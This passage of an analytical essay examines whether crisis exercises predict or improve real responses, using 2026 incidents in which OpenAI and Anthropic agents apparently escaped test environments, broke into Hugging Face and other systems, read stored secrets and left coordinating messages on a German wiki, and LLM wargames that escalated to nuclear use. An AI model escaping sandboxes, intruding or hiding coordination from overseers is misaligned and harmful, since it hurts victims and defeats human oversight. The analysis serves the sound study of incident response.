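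His players also had an easier task than people facing an ambiguous incident. They knew who the parties were and what each wanted, and their decisions fell into a short list of outcomes. So their success at forecasting how known opponents settle a dispute is only indirect evidence about what officials do when they don't know who the opponent is.

Role-playing's success seems to come from the exchange between the parties, which may matter more to designers of AI exercises than the percentages. In *Role thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked people to think carefully about how each party would see a conflict, but not to act it out. Over nine conflicts, novices were right 33 per cent of the time and naval postgraduate students 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups that played the roles and interacted with one another were right 60 per cent of the time. Nobody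 plays China in Robot Insurgency, so its players do something closer to role thinking than participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation did.

### The outbreak of war in 1914, and Vietnam

Charles and Margaret Hermann tried to reproduce a known crisis in much greater detail. They describe two runs in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (1967). Students played leaders of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia in the summer of 1914, under disguised names. The Hermanns chose students whose personality test results resembled what historians knew of the real leaders. Neither run ended in a general war, although one seemed close to it when time ran out.

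Two runs are too few to show that the simulation failed, and there is only one historical outcome to compare them with. If the real chance of war that summer was 50 per cent, a perfect simulation would still avoid war in both runs a quarter of the time (0.5²). If the chance was 90 per cent, this would happen only one time in a hundred. The result therefore counts against the simulation only to the extent that one already believes war was close to inevitable, and historians disagree about that. The same difficulty affects any comparison between an exercise and a single event. If 30 per cent of groups in a game launch a strike and the real government does not, that one decision does not show whether the 30 per cent figure was accurate.

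The Sigma games about Vietnam did come before the events. In September 1964, American officials played Sigma II, which examined whether gradually heavier bombing would make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South. In the game, North Vietnam instead sent more forces south, and the American side had to consider committing ground troops. In March 1965, the United States began sustained bombing and landed its first combat units. By the end of the year it had about 184,000 troops in South Vietnam, and the North was still fighting.

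The prediction was certainly a useful warning, but it is less clear what the game added. The control group of experts, rather than the players, decided that the bombing would fail, and some intelligence analysts already doubted that bombing would break Hanoi's will. So the match shows mainly that those experts understood North Vietnam. On the American side, some players helped make the real decisions a few months later. They were ideal players for the exercise, but the fact that the same people chose the same policy twice is weak evidence about exercises with other players.

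### Agents outside their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. At first, responders did not know who was responsible or, in some cases, that anything unusual was happening. The main AI exercises, including Robot Insurgency and the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, came a year before these real ambiguous incidents.

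Hugging Face, a victim, was the first company to comment publicly, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring had caught the intrusion, but it did not know which model the attacker had used. It fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and keys, called in outside investigators and reported the matter to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. A company might have taken all these steps after any break-in, and none of them depended on knowing the culprit.

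The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates OpenAI's discovery of its own role to 20 July. An alert the day before had flagged strange activity inside OpenAI's systems, but nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken the same ones. Until then, the two companies had been investigating the same incident separately. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a slightly different account from two people who spoke to Reuters, in which OpenAI made the connection when Hugging Face published its post on 16 July. In both accounts, Hugging Face announced the break-in before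 OpenAI realized it was responsible. OpenAI made its responsibility public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Once staff took the alert of 19 July seriously, they acted fairly fast. They began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert, though in the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that the whole family of internal research models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training of the model most involved. It found and shut down one more version four days later.

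Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and had it running again the next day, two days before agents resumed contact with the outside internet. OpenAI has since said that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. That is easy to see in hindsight, but a fair judgment of the 27 June decision would also depend on how many similar alerts the same staff had rightly dismissed.

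Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed the records of 141,006 evaluation runs, and within two days it had found six in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the first day of the review, told the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In one case, a model had uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry, whose automatic security system removed it after about an hour.

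People took the longest to recognise a third incident, which did no demonstrable damage. From 24 May, OpenAI agents left messages for one another on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. The agents returned two weeks later and made about 13,000 edits in a week. Outside researchers eventually worked out what had happened. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair, and the company acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it.

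| Incident | First known activity | AI company's first public statement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Break-ins by Claude models | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Messages on the German wiki | 24 May | 5 September | 104 days |

The quickest disclosure concerned the only victim that had already gone public. That break-in was also the most serious, so three cases can't show whether its severity or the victim's going public mattered more. They suggest that if nobody harmed by an incident is paying attention, outsiders will learn about it late or not at all.

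Investigators may never identify who was responsible for some incidents. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers has found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), nobody has traced the activity on most of the new sites to a company, and much of it lacks independent confirmation.

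### What governments did

The European Commission knew about the first two incidents before the public did. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes an official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately and that it would see whether to follow up more formally. It sent requests for information in October. In early December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

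Both companies had admitted responsibility, so doubt about who was to blame can't explain this pace. Part of the difficulty was legal, because some lawyers hold that the EU's AI Act covers only models already on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the European market.

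The wiki incident raised the question of when a company must report a model that behaves as nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. The code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that a case with no measurable harm has no obvious deadline. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission declined to say when.

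The president's technology adviser received a briefing within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and a White House official said he was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. Business Today's *OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident reaches White House; Lawmakers propose emergency kill switch* describes two bills that members of Congress proposed that week, one to let officials order a dangerous model shut down and another to require outside testing of the most advanced models. Two weeks later, critics as politically far apart as Steve Bannon and Senator Ron Wyden were blaming the administration's ties to technology companies for its limited response, according to Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026). In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve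 documents.

Slow or modest action by governments is common after accidents in other fields. The Option Space, a newsletter, compares past crises to see which led to international agreements. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought reforms in the United States but no treaty. After Chernobyl in 1986, countries agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The newsletter attributes this partly to the harm that had crossed borders and to an existing international agency that both Cold War blocs belonged to. As with Hugging Face, outsiders raised the alarm, since workers at a Swedish nuclear plant measured the radiation before Moscow admitted to an accident. The newsletter also lists clear attribution among the conditions for an agreement, but it draws these conditions from the same few famous cases it uses to illustrate them, so they are better treated as hypotheses.

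### Players and office-holders compared

The real responses match the exercises best on practical steps. Hugging Face took several "no-regret" measures like those players in Robot Insurgency had looked for, and OpenAI shut down its evaluation and then its models. Shutting down was much easier for OpenAI than it would have been for the players, because the company owned the machines and knew where they were.

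The European officials' trouble with thresholds also came up in the wiki incident, where regulators had no clear rule for when a company had to report. The exercises identified a real gap, but that doesn't show they predicted behaviour, because anyone who read the rules could have found the same gap.

In Robot Insurgency, players learn who the culprit is from a briefing. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face found out by comparing stolen credentials, and OpenAI turned out to be responsible. If OpenAI had kept worse logs or decided to say nothing, Hugging Face might still be looking for a criminal. A scenario would be closer to what happened if one player discovered in the second turn that its own test had caused the attack, and had to decide whether to tell the others.

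Knowing the culprit did not fully settle the cause either. OpenAI described its agents' behaviour as misaligned, meaning they acted against their developers' intentions. Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure, because its models had been told they had no internet access but a misconfigured test gave it to them. Even with the full records, both companies needed considerable interpretation to distinguish accident from intent, as Robot Insurgency's players had wanted to do.

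The largest difference is in urgency. Players recommended military action, emergency shutdowns and back channels to Beijing. The people who first met the real incidents treated them as an outage, as spam, or as an alert that did not justify stopping a test. Governments then asked questions and drafted bills. This does not show that players overreact, since their scenario began with 26 deaths and nobody is known to have died in the incidents of summer 2026. Ministers might respond to 26 deaths much as the players did, and the players might have shown little concern about a vandalised wiki. In the real incidents, on-call engineers and a website moderator made the first decisions, and the exercises leave such people out.

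The known incidents are also a sample skewed toward slow responses. If an engineer stopped an agent at the first odd log entry, there was probably nothing to disclose, so nobody can compare that response with what players did in a game.

None of this is a fair test, because no organiser had recorded what would count as a match. Epstein's scripted games were about the Hugging Face break-in itself, so they can't count as forecasts of it. The European investigations could provide a fairer test. As of early December 2026, nobody knew whether the Commission would fine the companies, accept promises from them or let the matter drop. Organisers could define those outcomes now, give several groups the public record, have some people play the Commission and others the companies, and publish the results before the real decision.

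One such forecast would prove very little. If AI exercises were right 60 per cent of the time, as Green's role-players were, and guessing were right 28 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 13 separate incidents to have a good chance of showing that the exercises do better than guessing. Three incidents came to light in the summer of 2026 alone, so a research group that began recording its forecasts could plausibly reach 13.

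## Does taking part change how people respond later?

An exercise can prepare people for an incident it did not predict. A ministry might rehearse an attack by a rogue AI agent, then respond well to an ordinary hacker because its staff now know whom to call. But an exercise can also predict a crisis accurately without changing how people respond, or train them so thoroughly for one kind of event that they mistake another kind for it.

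The most useful evidence comes from health services, which exercise often and sometimes face a similar emergency soon afterwards.

### Two rehearsals before the Manchester bombing

In March 2017, health services in Manchester rehearsed twice for an attack with mass casualties. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, ran in real time. Staff sent 187 simulated victims of a bombing and shooting at the airport to hospitals, which had to plan their care. Both exercises used a new plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would take. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and the health service used the plan, although it was still unfinished.

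Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, 79 of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. They note that earlier research, including a 2017 review by Skryabina, had found benefits straight after exercises but little evidence about real incidents. In their survey, 36 people had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not:

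| What responders reported | Exercised | Not exercised |
|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them (mean rating) | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| How effective their own response was (mean rating) | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination (mean rating) | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Their main role was clear | 92% | 90% |

Only the difference in training is statistically significant (p = 0.001). It is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the survey made 18 such comparisons. If exercises made no difference, the probability of at least one result that strong would be only about 2 per cent. But staff were not randomly assigned to the exercises, and people who make time for an exercise may feel better prepared anyway.

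People who had taken part in exercises did not rate their own response much higher than people who had not. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +0.5, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Both groups may also have benefited, because everyone worked under the plan that the exercises had tested, and some staff who had missed the exercises followed colleagues who had taken part. The comparison would not show a benefit that both groups shared.

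The interviews are more informative. One responder had learned in the exercise to leave space in the operating theatres for head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to surgery that night. Others described treating injured parents and children together, and fixing a problem with blood supplies before the attack. Researchers could check claims this specific against hospital records, but the study relies on what staff reported. Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence "strong" and "objective". That is too generous for a survey of volunteers, though they acknowledge the reliance on self-report and possible selection bias.

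The live exercise, Socrates, seems to have helped more than the tabletop, Elsa. Of the 28 respondents who took part in Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 for Elsa. This is discouraging for AI exercises, most of which are tabletops. But most of the respondents had hands-on jobs, while Elsa was mainly for commanders, so the survey may have missed the people Elsa helped most. The attack also came only two months after both exercises. One responder, who said they "just fell into training mode", could not say whether the same would have happened after six months.

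### What the police did not change

The police in Manchester had also rehearsed a terrorist attack, on a shopping centre, as part of Exercise Winchester Accord in May 2016. The Independent reports that the force duty officer, the inspector who runs the first stage of the response, could not keep up with the work. An inspector from the national inspectorate warned an assistant chief constable of the same risk that year. On the night of the bombing, the duty officer again had too much to do. The chair of the public inquiry called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity".

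Greater Manchester Police accepted the inquiry's findings in 2022 and admitted that it had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises. The police had a year to make changes and the hospitals had two months, so lack of time does not explain this. The hospitals had a plan that needed testing and staff who wanted to fix it, whereas apparently nobody had to act on what the police had found.

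The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because a public inquiry examined the police, while the evidence about the exercises' effect on hospitals came from staff who chose to answer a survey. But it shows why players' learning and an organisation's learning need separate measures. Every officer in Winchester Accord may have understood that the duty officer's job was impossible, but the force still left the next duty officer to do it.

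### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

Crimson Contagion was a much larger exercise, and its scenario closely resembled the COVID-19 pandemic that followed. In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spent four days rehearsing for a pandemic of a new influenza strain that started in China. Participants came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals.

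HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments. HHS also lacked the money for a response on the scale needed, and the country could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines. States did not know which channels to use to request information, and federal agencies were unsure of one another's roles.

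HHS completed the report in January 2020, the month the first American cases of COVID-19 appeared. Many of the same problems then arose during the pandemic. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Biodefense* (2021) that officials in eight of ten states described trouble coordinating emergency managers with public health staff, and all ten had trouble with the flow of information. HHS told the auditors that it had been too busy with the pandemic to address the exercise's findings.

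Five months is too short to build mask factories, so the exercise itself had little chance to make a difference. But several of its findings were old. GAO identified 74 biological exercises involving more than one federal agency between 2009 and 2019. It examined 19 after-action reports, from 11 exercises and 8 real-world responses, and found 155 areas for improvement that concerned several agencies. About two thirds of these (106) involved coordination or managing information, and they recurred throughout the decade. Agencies did not routinely compare results to find the causes. GAO could not obtain detailed documentation for 32 of the 74 exercises, in some cases because nobody had written a report or could find one.

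Homeland Security officials dispute the most pessimistic reading of this record. They told GAO that preparedness had improved steadily since the 2009 influenza pandemic because of lessons from exercises and real incidents, and cited new plans and staff from different agencies working in one centre. They may be right, because a response can improve a great deal and still be inadequate for a worse emergency. Nobody can say how much worse 2020 would have been without the exercises, because there is no similar country that held none to compare with. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, a study of exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, notes that countries that had exercised together reported a better response in 2009, though this is also self-reported.

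Crimson Contagion closely matched the later pandemic, but it did not cover bringing citizens home from abroad, and when the first flight from Wuhan landed in 2020, HHS agencies were confused about who was in charge. An organisation can therefore fail even after a realistic exercise, either by not fixing the problems it found or by not looking at what the scenario omitted. The first failure seems hard to correct. According to CIDRAP's *GAO report*, GAO found after the later mpox outbreak that HHS still had no department-wide programme for resolving recurring problems.

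### What followed the AI exercises

According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, CISA planned to put the lessons from its first AI exercise into a playbook, then test it in a second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. It held the second exercise and published the playbook in 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about an incident and what CISA may do with that information.

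This is a better record than the Manchester police's, because the exercises produced a document with a defined use. But a playbook improves a response only if people use it, and the public accounts of the Hugging Face break-in do not show whether that company or OpenAI consulted it. Somebody could still ask them, and their answers would be more useful than another count of participants.

CISA's first exercise also dealt with a different kind of incident, a cyberattack. In October 2026, CISA and two other federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent itself causes the problem. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices, which include drills, ways to shut an agent down quickly and a definition of a "near-miss". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces them to established cybersecurity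 guidance, tests of advanced models and a workshop in May 2026, but does not mention the 2024 exercises. More tabletops may follow, since MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* lists them as one way a planned group of specialists could find gaps.

The US Army reports faster results. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an Army article on EIN Presswire, credits an exercise with about 15 chief executives in September 2025 with launching Project ARIA, which covers AI tools for soldiers, budgeting and supply chains. After the second exercise, in April 2026, the head of Army Cyber Command had 19 items to work on. The Army secretary probably already intended to act on AI before inviting the executives, so the first exercise may have caused the project or merely provided an occasion to announce it.

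None of this measures whether players themselves respond differently afterwards. Skryabina and colleagues use Donald Kirkpatrick's standard model for evaluating training, which has four levels: whether people liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently and whether results improved. The published findings from RAND's and CISA's exercises mostly concern what players said or needed during play, which is not evidence of the third level, changed behaviour.

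*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, covers 15 papers, most of which evaluate only a single exercise. But in one of them, So (2019) surveyed players in an online tabletop exercise on children's emergencies before and after play, and again one and six months later. An AI exercise could do the same at modest cost with a short questionnaire. It could also use a comparison group, as in Levin-Banchik's 2018 study, which compared how well political science students retain knowledge with and without simulations. Remembering facts is very different from judging an unclear incident, so the later test in an AI exercise should be a new incident rather than a quiz.

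### When an exercise persuades

Much of the evidence that AI simulations change people's views is testimony. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was one of about a dozen players in a game based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems improve themselves until they surpass people. He played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it would put its own survival before humanity's good. Adler wrote afterwards that the simulation had changed his thinking.

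There is no reason to doubt him, but he was hardly neutral. He already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, and the organisers had selected the players. More importantly, a different roll of the dice would have given everyone a different story. The roll carried no information about how real AI systems will turn out, yet a player who spends an afternoon playing through the resulting disaster may think it more likely afterwards.

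Whether that is a fault depends on which belief changes. Officials who discover in a game that they have no list of the robots they would need to shut down have learned something true about their government. If they also leave thinking a robot uprising is more likely, they probably got that idea from the scenario's author, who would have written the same scenario whether the real chance was one in ten or one in ten thousand. Organisers could separate the two effects by asking players, before the game and some months later, how likely the event is and how ready their organisation is for it, but organisers who want to alarm officials have little incentive to do so.

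A changed belief about likelihood matters most when the next incident is ambiguous. Imagine that a company's monitoring raises 1,000 alarms a year, and 10 of them involve an agent that has escaped control. Before any training, staff disconnect the agent in 4 of those 10 cases and in 2 per cent of the harmless ones. After a vivid exercise about a rogue agent, they disconnect it in 8 of the 10, but also in 10 per cent of the harmless cases:

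| | Escaped agents disconnected (of 10) | Needless shutdowns (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 4 | 20 |
| After the exercise | 8 | 99 |

The exercise has stopped four more escapes but caused 79 more needless shutdowns. That is an improvement only if a missed escape does more than about 20 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. This may well be true for a laboratory testing its most capable model, where a shutdown wastes some computing time, but it may not be for a hospital whose patients depend on the system. So a drill that makes people quicker to suspect one cause can be worthwhile. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff would have done better to be more suspicious when they let a test continue in June 2026.

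The Manchester bombing is a real case of responders applying a prepared plan to an unclear event. The duty officer declared Operation Plato, the national plan for a marauding armed terrorist, although the attacker was a suicide bomber. This may have been sensible at first, when nobody could rule out gunmen. But Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* reports the inquiry's finding that he did not tell the other emergency services about the declaration or keep it under review. Overwork could explain these failures as well as training could, so they don't prove that training fixed his attention on the wrong threat. They do show that a drill for ambiguous incidents would need to teach people to recheck their first diagnosis while the response is under way.

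### Can people practise being unsure?

Practitioners can reply that this depends on how the exercise is designed. Organisers can use false alarms and unresolved endings, and can have a player ask every half hour whether the current plan still fits the facts. UK Resilience Academy's *Wargaming in a Resilience Context* introduces a paper by Rob Grayston, who wants emergency planners to borrow from military wargames because their own exercises too often follow a script nobody wants to challenge. He recommends real consequences, limited resources and time pressure. His argument is plausible, but it is a practitioner's case for the method and doesn't measure how the method affects players.

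The Manchester hospitals provide some indirect support. Staff who had taken part in exercises departed from normal practice on the night, for example in how they moved patients through the hospital, so rehearsal had not made them rigid. In the survey, 86 per cent of them said that the response had revealed limitations in their organisation's plan, compared with 64 per cent of those who had not, a difference that is barely statistically significant. But these responders knew they were treating many people with blast injuries, in numbers close to those they had rehearsed. Their flexibility is therefore weak evidence that practice would help an engineer decide whether there is an emergency.

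The October 2026 practices make such training more pressing, because their central definition requires a judgement that responders often cannot make at first. A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. If an attacker has hidden instructions in the agent's input, its actions count as instructed under the practices. The log of an agent that has just copied a customer database may look the same in either case. If a drill begins by announcing a "control incident", players don't practise the hardest part, which is deciding whether it is one.

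A company could test whether drills change how its own staff respond later. It could randomly assign engineers to drills that always end with a rogue agent, drills that mix rogue agents with faults, intruders and cases that nobody solves, or no drill. Three months later, it could add simulated alarms to their normal work, with their prior consent but without saying when, and record what they disconnect, whom they call and whether they change their minds. The company would need to count needless shutdowns as well as rogue agents caught. Otherwise the results would favour the first kind of drill, since engineers who disconnect everything catch every rogue agent.

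## Can language models stand in for human players?

Several of the experiments proposed so far need more people than anyone is likely to recruit. Detecting a fall in shutdowns from 80 to 60 per cent takes 164 teams, and every extra scenario or false alarm adds more. Large language models (LLMs) could play these roles cheaply. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks, say that AI players allow hundreds of runs in hours, whereas human games take months to reach dozens. Organisers can write each player's background and change one sentence of the briefing while holding everything else constant. LLMs also don't get bored by false alarms.

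All this is useful for learning about people only if the models' responses predict people's responses, and there is little evidence that they do.

### What an LLM player consists of

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a free program that uses language models as players in the usual way. On each turn, the program sends a model a description of the person it is playing, a record of the game so far, and a question such as "What action or actions do you take in response?" The record is the player's only memory of the game, so organisers can keep secrets by giving each player a different record. In a team, every member answers separately, and the model playing the team leader combines the answers.

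A language model can also act as the adjudicator. Snow Globe prompts the model to turn the players' plans into a story of what happens over a period such as the next month. When Hogan and Brennen added the instruction "Include unexpected consequences", the story included plausible events that no player had ordered. Snow Globe adds randomness to the model's answers, so no two runs are identical.

*Shall We Play a Game?*, a review by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues of 100 works on AI in wargames, treats how freely players may respond and how freely adjudicators may respond as separate choices for organisers. In the board game *Diplomacy*, for instance, players negotiate in their own words but fixed rules settle every move. In a seminar game, both players and adjudicators can respond freely. The review found that few researchers had tried to automate seminar games, which include most exercises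 about AI incidents.

A menu of options makes results easy to count, but Pozniak and Sania (2026) warn in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that multiple-choice answers can mislead when researchers treat them as a measure of overall judgement in diplomacy. In an ambiguous incident, a player may want to wait twelve hours or ask for another log, and the menu may not include either option.

Minor settings can change the results a great deal. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used a small model to replay an earlier game in which eight LLM-run countries choose from 27 actions over 14 days. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Having the model write private notes on de-escalation before each move cut it by 57 per cent. They ran each version only ten times,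 but both effects were statistically significant. This helps an official who wants calmer advice, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to imitate people, because no fact about people determines which temperature is correct.

The choice of model also affects adjudication. Epstein told two AI umpires to start from the rulebook's number and adjust it where a player's argument warranted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the number in 93 per cent of its rulings, while Claude Opus 5 kept it in 16 per cent.

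### Comparisons with people

The most direct comparison between language models and human players is still *Human vs. Machine*, the Stanford game about the Taiwan Strait. The researchers gave models the same briefing and options as the human teams. In each simulated game, a single model wrote all six players' discussion and then the team's decision. The researchers ran 80 games with each set-up.

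| Players | Actions, of 21, chosen about as often as people chose them | Aggressive after de-escalating in the first move |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

The middle column is weak evidence that the models behave like people, because "about as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a gap of less than about 18 percentage points would usually not be significant for an action that half of all teams choose. Oddly, the oldest and weakest model matched people on the most actions.

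The simulated discussions were much less like real ones. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that players had to argue their way to an agreement did not change this. Longer discussions made all three models more aggressive. Changing the players' backgrounds made no significant difference, even when the researchers described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. These models would therefore have been useless for finding out whether diplomats and officers respond differently to the same incident.

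The results were more encouraging on how players react to a changed fact, which matters more in a comparative game. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, like the human teams, responded to China's posture but not detectably to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-3.5 also responded to the training. However, in two of the three matches, neither the human teams nor the two GPT-4 models showed a detectable effect, and small samples can hide a real one.

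Hogan and Brennen did find that descriptions of players mattered. They simulated a dispute between two fictional countries, and armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two "doves" and 14 of 20 between two "hawks". But their descriptions were close to orders. Doves were to avoid war at all costs, and hawks were to pursue the national aim even if that meant starting a war. The Stanford researchers changed the players' characters but kept the president's priorities the same. The two results are compatible if LLM players follow goals more readily than they portray personalities.

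The Stanford models date from 2023 and 2024, so these findings are now mostly out of date. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, against groups of students in American graduate programmes. The four simulations covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Each group played a country or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options.

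The models picked the same option as the students 25 per cent (Grok) to 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 per cent of the time in the second. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the models did about as well as chance in the second round. An exercise on an ambiguous incident depends heavily on later rounds, when new evidence arrives and players have to revise their views.

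Gemini may have done better in the first round than its agreement with the students suggests. The 63 decisions amount to about three for each of the 22 roles, so it seems that only one group of students played each role. Nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two groups would agree half the time, Gemini was as good a substitute for a group of students as another group would have been. Playing each simulation with two or three classes would show how often student groups agree, though students are themselves uncertain substitutes for officials.

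### Why a thousand runs do not remove a bias

League and Dawson compare the problem to a butcher weighing a steak with a thumb on the scale. Weighing it a hundred times gives a very precise weight that is still too high.

Suppose researchers want to know how often human groups would shut down a suspect AI system, and shutdown rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A thousand runs of one model measure that model's rate to within about 3 points, but its rate could easily be 15 points from the average across models. Running ten models 100 times each reduces this second error to about 5 points (15/√10). If similar training text and methods raise all ten models' rates by 10 points, their average will still be 10 points too high, and more runs or more models of the same kind will not reveal this.

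Measuring a model's bias requires a comparison with something outside the models, such as human teams playing some of the same games. If a model's estimates were 10 points too high in five varied games, researchers could subtract 10 points from its estimate in a sixth. This works only if the bias is stable, and Solopova and colleagues' results suggest it is not. The models' agreement with the students changed between rounds and was highest in the wildfire scenario and lowest in the Arctic one.

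Researchers can also compare models with history. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares the models' actions with what states did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. But models may already know how famous crises ended. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), an LLM-driven game of the Cuban missile crisis ended in de-escalation in 93 per cent of 60 runs. That matches the real outcome, but many books and articles that developers use for training describe how the crisis ended.

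### The dispute over nuclear escalation

A 2026 disagreement about nuclear wargames brought these problems to a wider audience. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions came from a menu of 30 descriptions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

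Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Across about 650 choices, the three models never picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents escalated an already extreme choice.

League and Dawson expected something similar, but their players showed restraint. The game involved two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute, and the players could take any action they could describe. The countries avoided war both before and after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They conclude that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather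 than the models' disposition, but concede that a few runs of each version can't settle it. With three runs of each, for example, if every run of one version escalated and no run of another did, a split like that would still occur by chance one time in twenty.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute language models' failure to de-escalate to their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the public record.

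The two experiments also differ in format, since Payne used a menu and League and Dawson did not. Together they leave one combination untried:

| | No stated goal | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | Restraint (League and Dawson) | Nuclear use (League and Dawson) |
| Menu of actions | Not tried | Nuclear use (Payne) |

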